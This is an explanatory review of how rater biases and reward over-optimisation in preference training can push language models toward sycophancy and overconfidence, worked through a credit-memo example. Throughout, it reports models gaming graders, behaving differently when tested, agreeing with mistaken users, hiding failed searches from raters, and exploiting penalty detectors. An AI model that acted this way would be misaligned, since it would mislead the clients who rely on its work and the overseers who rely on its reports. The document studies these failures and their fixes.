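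Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a worry from the lectures that is close to this section's argument. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores and not for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

These remarks come from someone who knows the training methods very well, and they support the premise that a capable model can predict its ratings. They support the conclusion less strongly, because a model that behaves differently when it notices a test may not be seeking approval in everything it writes. Scores also come from automatic tests, so gaming them is not a problem only with human ratings.

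Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview in which Christiano expected better graders, and fixes for the ways models cheat on their tasks, to help for the next few generations of models. He doubted whether they would still work for superintelligence. His view is fairly encouraging for someone who wants a model to write credit memos next year.

### Honest habits

Tyre accepts much of Wentworth's argument but doubts that seeking high ratings would replace every other motive. Tyre argues that training rewards a mixture of looking right and being right, so some tendency to be right should survive. Wentworth replies that seeking high ratings has an advantage even if looking right and being right differ only in some cases, and that everyday ratings already differ a good deal from what people want.

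For an analyst, the mixture would probably vary by subject, since raters can check a sum far more easily than a probability. A model that learned to be careful with arithmetic but not with probabilities might serve a client worse than one careless with both, because a client who checked the arithmetic and found it correct would then trust the probabilities too.

Tyre suggests that simple honest habits form early in training, before a model can predict its raters, but also describes a difficulty with this idea. The habits have to generalise, though not too far. A model that learned only not to overstate the default risk of airlines might still overstate it for shipping firms. But if the model generalises as far as the process that produced its ratings, it will drop the honest habit wherever raters don't reward it.

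Tyre wonders whether, in the limit, every rating favours pleasing the raters at least as much as it favours the honest habit. A Bayesian calculation shows how quickly this could add up. Suppose the rule "match confidence to the evidence" implies a 20% chance that raters will choose a memo like A, and the rule "write what raters like" implies an 80% chance. Each such choice multiplies the odds in favour of the second rule by four, so ten in a row multiply them by about a million. Training a neural network isn't Bayesian inference, though, and it may do little to change a habit that already earns good ratings most of the time.

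Wentworth also doubts that habits will have much influence in a more capable AI. In Wentworth's view, a system is general roughly to the extent that it plans with a model of the world instead of relying on built-in instincts. People are a mix of instincts and planning, but an AI that keeps training after it becomes generally capable might be much less of a mix. Wentworth calls this a very rough claim.

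Tyre replies that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was already pretty general but seemed closer to a pile of overlapping heuristics. Seeing GPT-4 made Tyre put less weight on arguments about what AI will obviously be like. Tyre still tentatively agrees that a truly general AI would do some planning of the kind Wentworth describes.

A model can become a bad analyst without planning. If raters keep choosing memos like A, a model that works entirely by habit will learn to write 95%, even if nothing in it represents who the client is or why raters liked the figure. Whether the fault comes from habit or planning matters more when developers try to correct it. A habit of overconfidence should show up when they test the model on old cases with known outcomes, and further training could reduce it. But a model that predicts how its evaluators will respond could be well calibrated on the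 test and still overconfident with the client.

Approval doesn't have to mean flattery, either. Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), gives the example of Alex, a person who admires an honest man called Hugh. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But Alex imagines what Hugh would think of the plan now, not how pleased Hugh would be once it had worked, and the plan looks appalling. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is a training scheme of Christiano's that Byrnes doubts would work.)

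The client in the memo example might similarly be pleased with memo A but furious to learn the analyst had raised the figure to please them. A model that judged its drafts by the client's standards for honest work would write memo B. But a thumbs-up records only how the client felt about the finished memo. No client could inspect every draft a model considers, so the model would need a learned substitute for the client's judgment, and the substitute could be wrong as well. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to solve this.

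## Are raters' mistakes random or systematic?

Raters make both random mistakes and mistakes that follow a pattern, and collecting more ratings removes only the random ones. But most measurements of these mistakes come from tasks much simpler than a credit memo, and several concern values or tone, where there may be no right answer to compare the ratings with.

To find systematic mistakes, researchers have to compare ratings with the truth, or at least with the judgement of people who have checked the answers. Having a rater score the same answer again only tests consistency. Very different scores show that the rater is unreliable, but a rater who gives the same score every time may be making the same mistake every time.

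### Confident wording

One of the clearest patterns in raters' mistakes comes from early work on factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) hired crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for pay, to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. The researchers told the models to sound authoritative in some texts and cautious and unsure in others, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers marked whether each text contained factual errors, and the researchers then checked 300 texts for each type of error themselves.

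The crowdworkers missed many errors, and how many they missed depended on the tone of the text, which careless clicking would not explain. The share of texts they marked as factually wrong was too low by about 5 percentage points for cautious texts, 16 for texts with no instruction about tone, and 22 for assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in those with no instruction, although the researchers had found fewer.

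This puts memo B, the cautious one, at a disadvantage. But the experiment was limited because the researchers acted as the experts and knew what they were testing for. The texts written to sound unsure were also shorter and contained fewer claims, so tone was not the only thing that changed. A separate group rated assertive texts much higher for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match), but people may perceive good writing as assertive.

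Hosking and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a general impression affects judgements about specific qualities. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in texts that answered a different request from the one on the screen, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a text less accurate. A developer who asks raters for separate scores on accuracy, reasoning and style may therefore get three scores that all reflect the same general impression.

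### Agreement with the reader

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) looked for patterns in 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 described each pair of replies in terms of 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature swayed the raters.

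Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply won, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped a reply win. A single feature changed the chance of winning by at most six percentage points, so if two replies were otherwise equal, the one that agreed with the user might win 56% of the time. This effect matters little when one memo is plainly better, but it matters more for memos A and B, which many raters would find close. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it.

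In a second experiment, the raters had no beliefs of their own to defend. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that corrected the misconception and a reply that argued for it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The researchers deliberately made the choice difficult by picking the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts for each false reply.

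Raters can reward agreement with a user without wanting to flatter anyone. They may find a well-written falsehood convincing because they don't know the subject. Asking them to be less deferential wouldn't help, but letting them look things up might.

### How reliably people grade analysis

Both of those papers concern short replies and simple texts, and there is much less evidence on analysts' reports. US intelligence agencies grade their reports with an official rating scale based on the directive's standards, but van Gelder (2019), in *the odni rating scale issues abound*, knew of no published research on its reliability from before 2017. The agencies may have done unpublished research.

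*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes two early tests. In the first, 41 postgraduate students graded 27 reports on invented intelligence problems. Three students graded each report, after about half an hour to learn the scale. Agreement among the students was 0.29, where 1 is perfect, and their grades also had a correlation of only 0.29 with those of more experienced evaluators.

In the second test, 36 other students first practised in groups of two or three, with 45 minutes to read a sample report and agree on a grade. Agreement on the reports with three graders then rose to 0.61. That is a large gain for such short training, but the samples were so small that the margin of error around each figure includes zero.

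The design may also have made the training look more effective than it was. The researchers chose the reports that had caused the most disagreement in the first test, and some of that disagreement would probably have gone away by chance. Students who had practised together also then graded the same report, so they may have agreed because they had just settled on a shared reading of the scale, right or wrong. More encouragingly, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* reports that training also brought the students' grades closer to those of the experienced evaluators, who had not been in the practice groups.

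Those evaluators judged the quality of the reasoning. The researchers left it to a later study to test whether reports with good grades turn out to be accurate.

### Whether good grades go with accurate forecasts

The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants forecast world events and often explained their reasoning. In the last season, other forecasters who had worked on the same questions rated some of these explanations from one to five, using a checklist of good forecasting habits. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 explanations, with what later happened.

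The average rating of an explanation had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast, but the correlation across forecasters was 0.40. A single outcome is a noisy test of a forecast, so the first figure is weaker evidence against the raters than it seems. In a related analysis by Karvetski and colleagues, even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season had a correlation of just 0.13 with the accuracy of individual forecasts.

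Models learn from choices between two answers, so it helps to turn these correlations into choices. If ratings and accuracy both followed bell curves, the better-rated of two items would also be the more accurate one with probability

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. That gives about 52% for single forecasts and 63% for forecasters. Real accuracy scores don't follow a neat bell curve, so these are rough figures. Both are above half, which is what the averaging argument needs. But each explanation had about eleven ratings on average, so averaging had already removed much of the random error. Another hundred ratings would probably not lift the 52% by much.

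Length seems to explain part of the problem. The length of an explanation had a correlation of 0.62 with its average rating, which accounts for almost 40% of the variance in ratings. Across the whole tournament, length had almost no relation to forecast accuracy. Better forecasters did tend to write somewhat more (a correlation of 0.24), so raters who reward length will favour forecasters who are slightly better on average. But a model can learn to write longer memos without becoming a better forecaster.

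The explanations contained more information about accuracy than the raters picked up. Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, score each explanation on sixty features of good and bad reasoning. A formula based on these scores had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy, compared with 0.07 for the raters on the same forecasts. The comparison somewhat favors the formula, because the researchers had fitted it to known outcomes. On a newer set of forecasts, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the formula did, but they were much worse at predicting the accuracy of forecasters.

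The raters never saw the probabilities, so they could judge whether an explanation was sensible but not whether 95% should have been 70%, which is the only difference between memos A and B. GPT-4o's scores are weak evidence that confidence is a poor guide. An extremely confident explanation was among the strongest signs of a bad forecast, but a similar feature, "Inevitable or Impossible", was a sign of a good one.

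A direct test would show readers probability forecasts from an overconfident adviser and a calibrated one, and ask which adviser they prefer. None of these experiments did that. The results on assertive wording suggest that many readers would pick the overconfident adviser, but that is a guess based on experiments with news summaries and how-to guides. Readers who could see a long record of outcomes might well choose differently.

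### Experts and lay raters

Hiring experts is the obvious remedy for raters who don't know the subject, but a developer who chooses raters by how well they agree with each other may pick crowdworkers instead. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 in which crowdworkers and experts scored the same texts. The average scores of the two groups had almost no correlation. The crowdworkers agreed with each other slightly more (0.49) than the experts did in their first round (0.41), and the experts reached 0.71 only in a second round.

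Newer comparisons cover emotional support and empathy. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged how far a model's replies soothed people, reframed their problem or endorsed what they said. Agreement on these was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 between the experts, and 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 among lay raters. The two sets of figures use different statistics, so the gap is approximate. Averaging the lay ratings helped a good deal, bringing agreement with the experts' average to 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, which suggests that much of the lay raters' disagreement was random.

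In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy, perhaps because they gave people credit for meaning well. If most crowdworkers are too generous in the same way, their average rating will be too generous as well.

These studies treat the experts' opinion as the standard, so they can't detect the experts' mistakes. That is reasonable for empathy, where it is hard to think of a better standard, but a default forecast can be checked against what happened to the firm. A useful study would have credit analysts and lay people rate the same old memos, then compare both sets of ratings with the outcomes. None of these researchers ran one. An analyst could probably spot a misread loan agreement that a crowdworker would miss. It is less clear that the analyst would resist an attractive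 layout, since format and style also swayed the professionals in the GDPval tests.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Some ratings may not reflect any settled judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two public datasets in which people had scored AI replies or the harmfulness of requests on 100-point scales. When one person had rated two nearly identical items, they counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. About 20% of these pairs were inconsistent in the first dataset and 36% in the second. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100, and a similar request in different words a score of 0.

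The annotators' inconsistency skewed the ratings in one direction, although much of it looks like random noise that averaging would cancel out. In the second dataset, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

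Ghafouri and colleagues also describe the 13.2 points as the shift that filtering causes in the average rating, but in their detailed results it is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half that gap. The lean also doesn't prove that the consistent annotators were right, since someone who gave every request a score of 100 would be perfectly consistent and would also push the average up. Whether filtering produces a better reward model is still an open question, as the researchers say.

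How harmful a request is depends partly on values, so these numbers don't carry over directly to forecasts, but the mechanism might. A rater with no view on whether a firm will default still has to choose between memo A and memo B, and may form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, such as firm wording. Ghafouri and colleagues found no background or personality traits that predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so it's difficult to screen them out in advance.

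Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker check than it sounds. Wu, who ran the swapped-label tests described earlier, also ran an experiment on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI replies and then justified each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected reply as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

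One participant had chosen a correct explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The page showed only one reply, so participants had to rely on memory, and some may have noticed the swap without saying so. The experiment shows that a fluent justification is poor evidence that a rater had a good reason when choosing, but it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. The participants compared general-purpose replies, so their choices depended on taste as well as facts. A credit analyst who has spent an hour on two memos would presumably remember more.

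### Raters who work under the same conditions

Raters can also make the same mistake because they do the same job. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that long or distressing work may change what raters reward. For instance, people who spend weeks labelling disturbing content might start to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation. Since many raters work for the same contractors under the same rules, their preferences could shift together.

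The effect on an average is easy to work out. Suppose that n raters score a memo, that they share a constant bias b, and that their remaining errors have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ with each other. The expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding raters shrinks only the last part of the error. If raters mark a cautious memo down by one point out of ten, σ is two points and ρ is 0.2, a single rater is typically off by about 2.2 points, 25 raters by 1.4 and a thousand raters by 1.3. The correlation also makes raters agree more, so a developer who judges quality by agreement could mistake the problem for a sign of good work.

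Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and propose ways to test it, but they have not measured the effect. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers. Their hypothesis concerns emotional tone. For a credit memo, time pressure seems a more likely cause of systematic mistakes. If a contractor allows ten minutes per comparison, raters will all skip the loan agreements and judge by the same two pages.

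### What averaging, training and screening can remove

Averaging raters' scores removes mistakes that differ from person to person, and it greatly improved the lay ratings of emotional support. It doesn't remove biases that most raters seem to share, such as trusting a confident tone or preferring longer answers.

Training can give raters a common understanding of the scale. It can probably also weaken some biases that developers know about. For example, trainers can tell raters not to reward length and show them a short memo that deserved to win. Hosking and colleagues expect well-trained, well-paid raters to make fewer of the errors found in their study, but they did not test this. Training can't make up for evidence that raters never see, and it can pass on the trainers' mistakes. If trainers think a good forecast sounds decisive, they will make raters more consistent but less accurate.

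How well screening works depends on what developers screen for. Attention checks catch people who aren't reading, but the crowdworkers who trusted assertive texts were mostly paying attention. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers rated the off-topic text lower than its neighbour more than 97% of the time.

A more sophisticated approach screens and weights raters by how well they agree with others. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable each annotator is and which answer is truly better, going back and forth until the two estimates fit together. They then give more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. The weight depends on

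s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of the reliability-weighted votes for one answer. With five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote has an s of 1, a vote of four to one has 0.28 and a vote of three to two has 0.03. Even an evenly split comparison keeps some weight in the end. Models trained this way did better on standard tests than models trained by common methods.

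This should work well against careless annotators, whose votes look random next to everyone else's. But the votes are the method's only information about the truth. If four annotators regularly prefer memos like A and the fifth prefers memos like B, the fifth looks unreliable. The method would give that person less influence and treat the mistake the other four share as a dependable signal.

Developers could avoid this by screening raters on old cases with known outcomes. If raters pick the more accurate of two forecasts 52% of the time, it takes roughly 2,000 comparisons to distinguish them from people guessing at random. If they instead compare two analysts' whole records and pick the more accurate analyst 63% of the time, fewer than 60 comparisons would be enough, although each one requires many forecasts from both analysts. Even raters who passed such a test could share a blind spot about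 a kind of firm or crisis that the old cases did not include.

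## When training enlarges a rater's mistakes

Training can turn a slight bias that raters share into a large one in the model. The comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analysed suggest that, when two replies are otherwise equal, raters might choose the one that agrees with the user 56% of the time. A model that copied those choices would agree with users only slightly too often. But training rewards a model for scoring as high as it can, which can push its answers much further towards agreement than the raters' own preferences.

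### How a small bias grows

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes a behaviour more common. They start from the policy formula, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(β × reward) and divides by the constant Z. Suppose that a share p of the starting model's answers agree with a user who is wrong. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β × reward) over those answers, and m₀ the average over the answers that correct the user. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

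p′ = p m₁ / Z, where Z = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀

and subtracting p gives the change:

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Everything here except m₁ − m₀ is positive, so agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. For behaviours that vary by degree, the change is the covariance between the behaviour and exp(β × reward), divided by Z. Both quantities are calculated from the starting model's answers, so a developer could in principle predict the direction of the change before training.

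Suppose 30% of a model's drafts are like memo A and the rest are like memo B, and the raters' bias gives every A draft one extra point of reward. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point advantage means 73% of raters choose A over B. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of A by e, or about 2.7, so A's share rises from 30% to 54% at β = 1 and 90% at β = 3.

| Difference in reward | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
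|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scores 1 point more | 30% | 54% | 90% | over 99% |
| A scores 0.24 points more (56% of raters choose it) | 30% | 35% | 47% | 83% |
| B scores 1 point more | 30% | 14% | 2% | under 1% |
| A scores 1 point more but is rare at first | 1% | 3% | 17% | over 99% |

The 56% preference in the second row has a modest effect under weak pressure and a very large one under strong pressure. If raters prefer B, the same process removes most of the overconfident memos. The last row shows the effect of the factor p(1 − p). A model that gives the right answer almost regardless of what the user believes produces few drafts that agree with the user for training to reinforce, so moderate pressure changes little.

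When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers)

Under weak pressure, then, whether training increases agreement depends only on whether agreeing answers score higher on average. With a one-point gap in average score and β at 0.1, A's share rises by about 0.1 × 0.21, from 30% to 32%.

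When you draw N drafts and keep the highest scorer, only the order of the scores matters. If every A draft outscores every B draft, however slightly, the winner is an A unless all N drafts are Bs. If 70% of drafts are Bs, the chance of an A is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76% for four drafts and 99.7% for sixteen.

### A few strong preferences against many mild ones

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still train a model to agree less, because strong preferences affect the scores far more than mild ones do. A 60% preference puts two memos' scores 0.41 apart, while a 99% preference puts them 4.6 apart.

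For example, 73% of raters might prefer A to an ordinary B draft, but one B draft in twenty quotes the clause that lets the firm postpone its repayments, and 98% of raters prefer that draft to A. A wins about 70% of all comparisons. At β = 0.3, A's share of the model's drafts rises from 30% to 33%, as the majority preference would suggest, but at β = 1 it falls to 12%. The B drafts that quote the clause score four points above A, and the exponential gives them more weight as β increases. The same would happen with flattery if a few flattering drafts had exceptionally high scores.

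Strong dislike has a weaker effect. Suppose that nine in ten A drafts beat B 60% of the time, while the tenth contains an obvious blunder and wins only 1% of the time. The average score of the A drafts is then slightly lower than B's, so very weak pressure makes A drafts less common. But stronger pressure mainly removes the drafts with blunders and keeps the polished ones, and A's share rises to 37% at β = 1. By this arithmetic, a developer gains more from a few honest memos that raters find outstanding than from a few flattering memos that they find appalling.

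These examples assume that a single scale of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case with four answers where no such scale exists. In that case, the raters favour agreement on average, but the best-fitting scores favour correction.

### What real reward models prefer

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement higher. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the replies.

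The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The researchers then had a different model answer the same prompts and kept the highest-scoring of N replies. As N grew, the selected reply endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward model gave higher scores to agreement, and less often on the other prompts. This second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

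The direction of these shifts is not very surprising, because the same reward model measured the preference and picked the winning replies. But a preference measured on one model's replies carried over to another's, which is useful because developers can look for it before they train.

The 30 to 40% figure is less certain. The instruction to support the user may also have made the replies more encouraging or less hedged, and the researchers did not separate those effects from agreement. A few prompts have no wrong answer, such as one that asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. The reward models preferred the correction on most prompts, so more pressure made the model more accurate on those.

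Shapira and colleagues expect a stronger preference for agreement when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. They have not tested this. If they are right, a thumbs-up from the client is a riskier training signal than a rating from an annotator with no view about the firm.

### A penalty for agreeing

Developers could stop the growth by taking points away from answers that agree with a mistaken user:

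corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from becoming more common is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

When every A draft has one extra point, m₁/m₀ equals e^β and λ equals 1, which cancels the bias and leaves A at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the outcome of training as little as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It should therefore preserve most of the other qualities that raters reward. It does not reduce the sycophancy the starting model already had.

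Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to detect sycophantic replies, and combined its output with the ordinary reward. Using this corrected reward to pick the best of N replies reduced sycophancy.

A reliable detector is hard to build. Shapira and colleagues point out that a text can endorse a view through the material it includes and how it frames that material, and that a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. A memo could open with a paragraph on how uncertain the outcome is and still put the chance of default at 95%.

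The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, and nobody knows during training whether a user's forecast is wrong. Penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict clients who are right. In the example of the two memos, the client is right that default is likely and wrong only about how likely. To penalise memo A correctly, the detector would need the 70% figure that the evidence supports, and a developer who had that figure would have little need for raters.

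### Raters who see only part of the evidence

Raters who can't see all the evidence may reward a misleading memo even if they have no preference for agreement. Lang and colleagues analyse a model in which the rater's score is an average over everything that might have happened out of view, weighted by how likely each possibility seems.

Suppose a model has to search court records for lawsuits against the firm, and the search fails. A memo that admits the failure is worth −2 to the client. A memo that hides it is worth −4, because the client will assume that somebody checked. When a memo doesn't mention lawsuits, the rater thinks there is a probability h that the model hid a failed search. Otherwise, the rater assumes, the question didn't call for a search and the omission does no harm. The rater therefore gives the memo −4h. If h is 20%, that is −0.8, which is higher than the −2 for admitting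 the failure, so training teaches the model to hide failed searches. Admitting the failure gets the higher rating only if h is above 50%.

In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the software assistant that can hide error messages began reporting honestly at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

Raters can also be too suspicious. If they assume that every omission conceals a failure, the model gets higher ratings for documenting each routine check, even if the client would prefer a short memo. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and call hiding failures deceptive inflation. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

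They prove that if training on such ratings leads away from the best policy, at least one of these two faults must appear. The trained policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does but is worth less, so the rater must either overrate it more or underrate it less than they do the best policy. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

Developers could correct for this if they knew what raters believe about the things they can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where ordinary training had produced the wrong behaviour. When they gave the training procedure the rater's exact beliefs, it produced the best behaviour in three of the four, though one of those successes was luck. It failed in the fourth because two outcomes looked identical to the rater, so the ratings could not show how much better one was than the other.

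Real raters' beliefs are much harder to specify. Someone who reads a two-page credit memo doesn't assign a probability to everything the loan agreements might contain.

### When more pressure makes the answers worse

Reward models add their own errors to those of the raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when developers optimise a language model hard against a reward model with such errors. Because human ratings would have cost too much, a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons in the raters' place. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and treated the large one's score as true quality.

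True quality rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the drift from the starting model. When the researchers picked the best of N answers, true quality followed

d × (a − b × d)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. On the first curve, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then held up in a test with N up to 60,000.

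A small example shows why quality can rise before it falls. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model has three possible answers. Two of them have starting probabilities of 49% each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of only 0.4, but it triggers an irrelevant feature that makes up 40% of the reward. If the two common answers lack that feature entirely and the rare one has it in full, their rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the policy formula gives these results:

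| β | Average reward | Average true acceptability | Share of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 30 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 45% |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

(The values of β are larger than in the memo example because the rewards are closer together.) At first, training mostly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one, so the reward appears to work well. The bad answer is so rare that a developer could easily miss it in a few dozen samples from the starting model.

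A bad answer can also interfere with training even if its reward isn't the highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines algorithms that improve a model step by step. If a bad answer's reward is above the model's current average but below the best answer's, the model can move towards the bad answer first and stall there.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons each raised true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The usual penalty for drift worked no better than stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

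The same problem occurs in methods that skip the reward model and train a language model directly on comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the curve Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much pressure a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, with M comparisons and a permitted drift of K, true quality can rise by at most roughly

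s × √(2 × min(K, log M))

where s is the standard deviation of quality among the possible answers. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies about s × √(2 log n) above the average, and M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers. The model assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, so a policy can't reliably pick an answer better than the best one that raters compared.

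The prediction about M held up well in experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the raters, even though real reward models generalise to new answers. As the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, peak quality closely followed √(log M). Peak quality still followed this pattern when random errors had reversed a third of the labels.

This is very slow growth. Doubling √(log M) from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The permitted drift should grow only in line with log M, so a developer who buys ten times as many ratings can afford to optimise only a little harder. (New ratings of the model's latest answers may help more than further ratings of old ones.)

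In the experiments with a stand-in for the raters, true quality was defined as the stand-in's ratings, so the decline comes entirely from the reward model's failure to predict those ratings. If biased human raters also judged the model trained on their ratings, their bias would not show up as a decline, because they would approve of the answers it had encouraged. Only a comparison with the truth, or with the judgements of better-informed people, would reveal the bias.

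### How extreme the errors are

Over-optimisation can be much worse if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error, as a commenter did in the exchange between Tyre and Wentworth. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Errors that follow a bell curve are light-tailed, so huge ones practically never occur.

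Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Before training, an error above 100,000 then has a probability of one in a million billion. If a model learned to produce answers overrated by that much five times in 100,000, its average score would rise by at least five points, while its drift would be only about 0.001. The penalty would be tiny, and the other answers would be no better than before. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, the same change would require a drift of about 250,000, and the penalty would easily prevent it.

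Kwa and colleagues prove in general that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no drift and no improvement in true quality. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

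The tail of true quality matters too. When a memo gets an extremely high score, either the memo is extremely good or the error is extremely large, and whichever has the heavier tail is the more likely explanation. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to that of true quality. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

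The evidence on actual reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A model would have to drift by about 13 to produce the best of these strings 1% of the time, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and its experiments used artificially heavy-tailed rewards. But a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

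Over-optimisation can lower quality even when errors have light tails, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Gao and colleagues note that independent bell-curve noise would only slow the rise in quality, so something else must have reversed it. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is that the errors depend on the answer's quality.

They give an example of how this can happen even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose raters recognise excellent and terrible memos but often misjudge middling ones, rating them too high as often as too low. If those misjudgements are large compared with the real differences between memos, nearly all the top scores go to middling memos that raters happened to overrate. Memo A, which got the direction right but the confidence wrong, might well be one of them.

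Developers can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward, but a cap causes problems when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses if its reward had a ceiling and a floor. Similarly, a model trained as a credit analyst with capped scores could lose little more for missing a ruinous default than for missing a late payment.

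## Have rated models become more convincing than correct?

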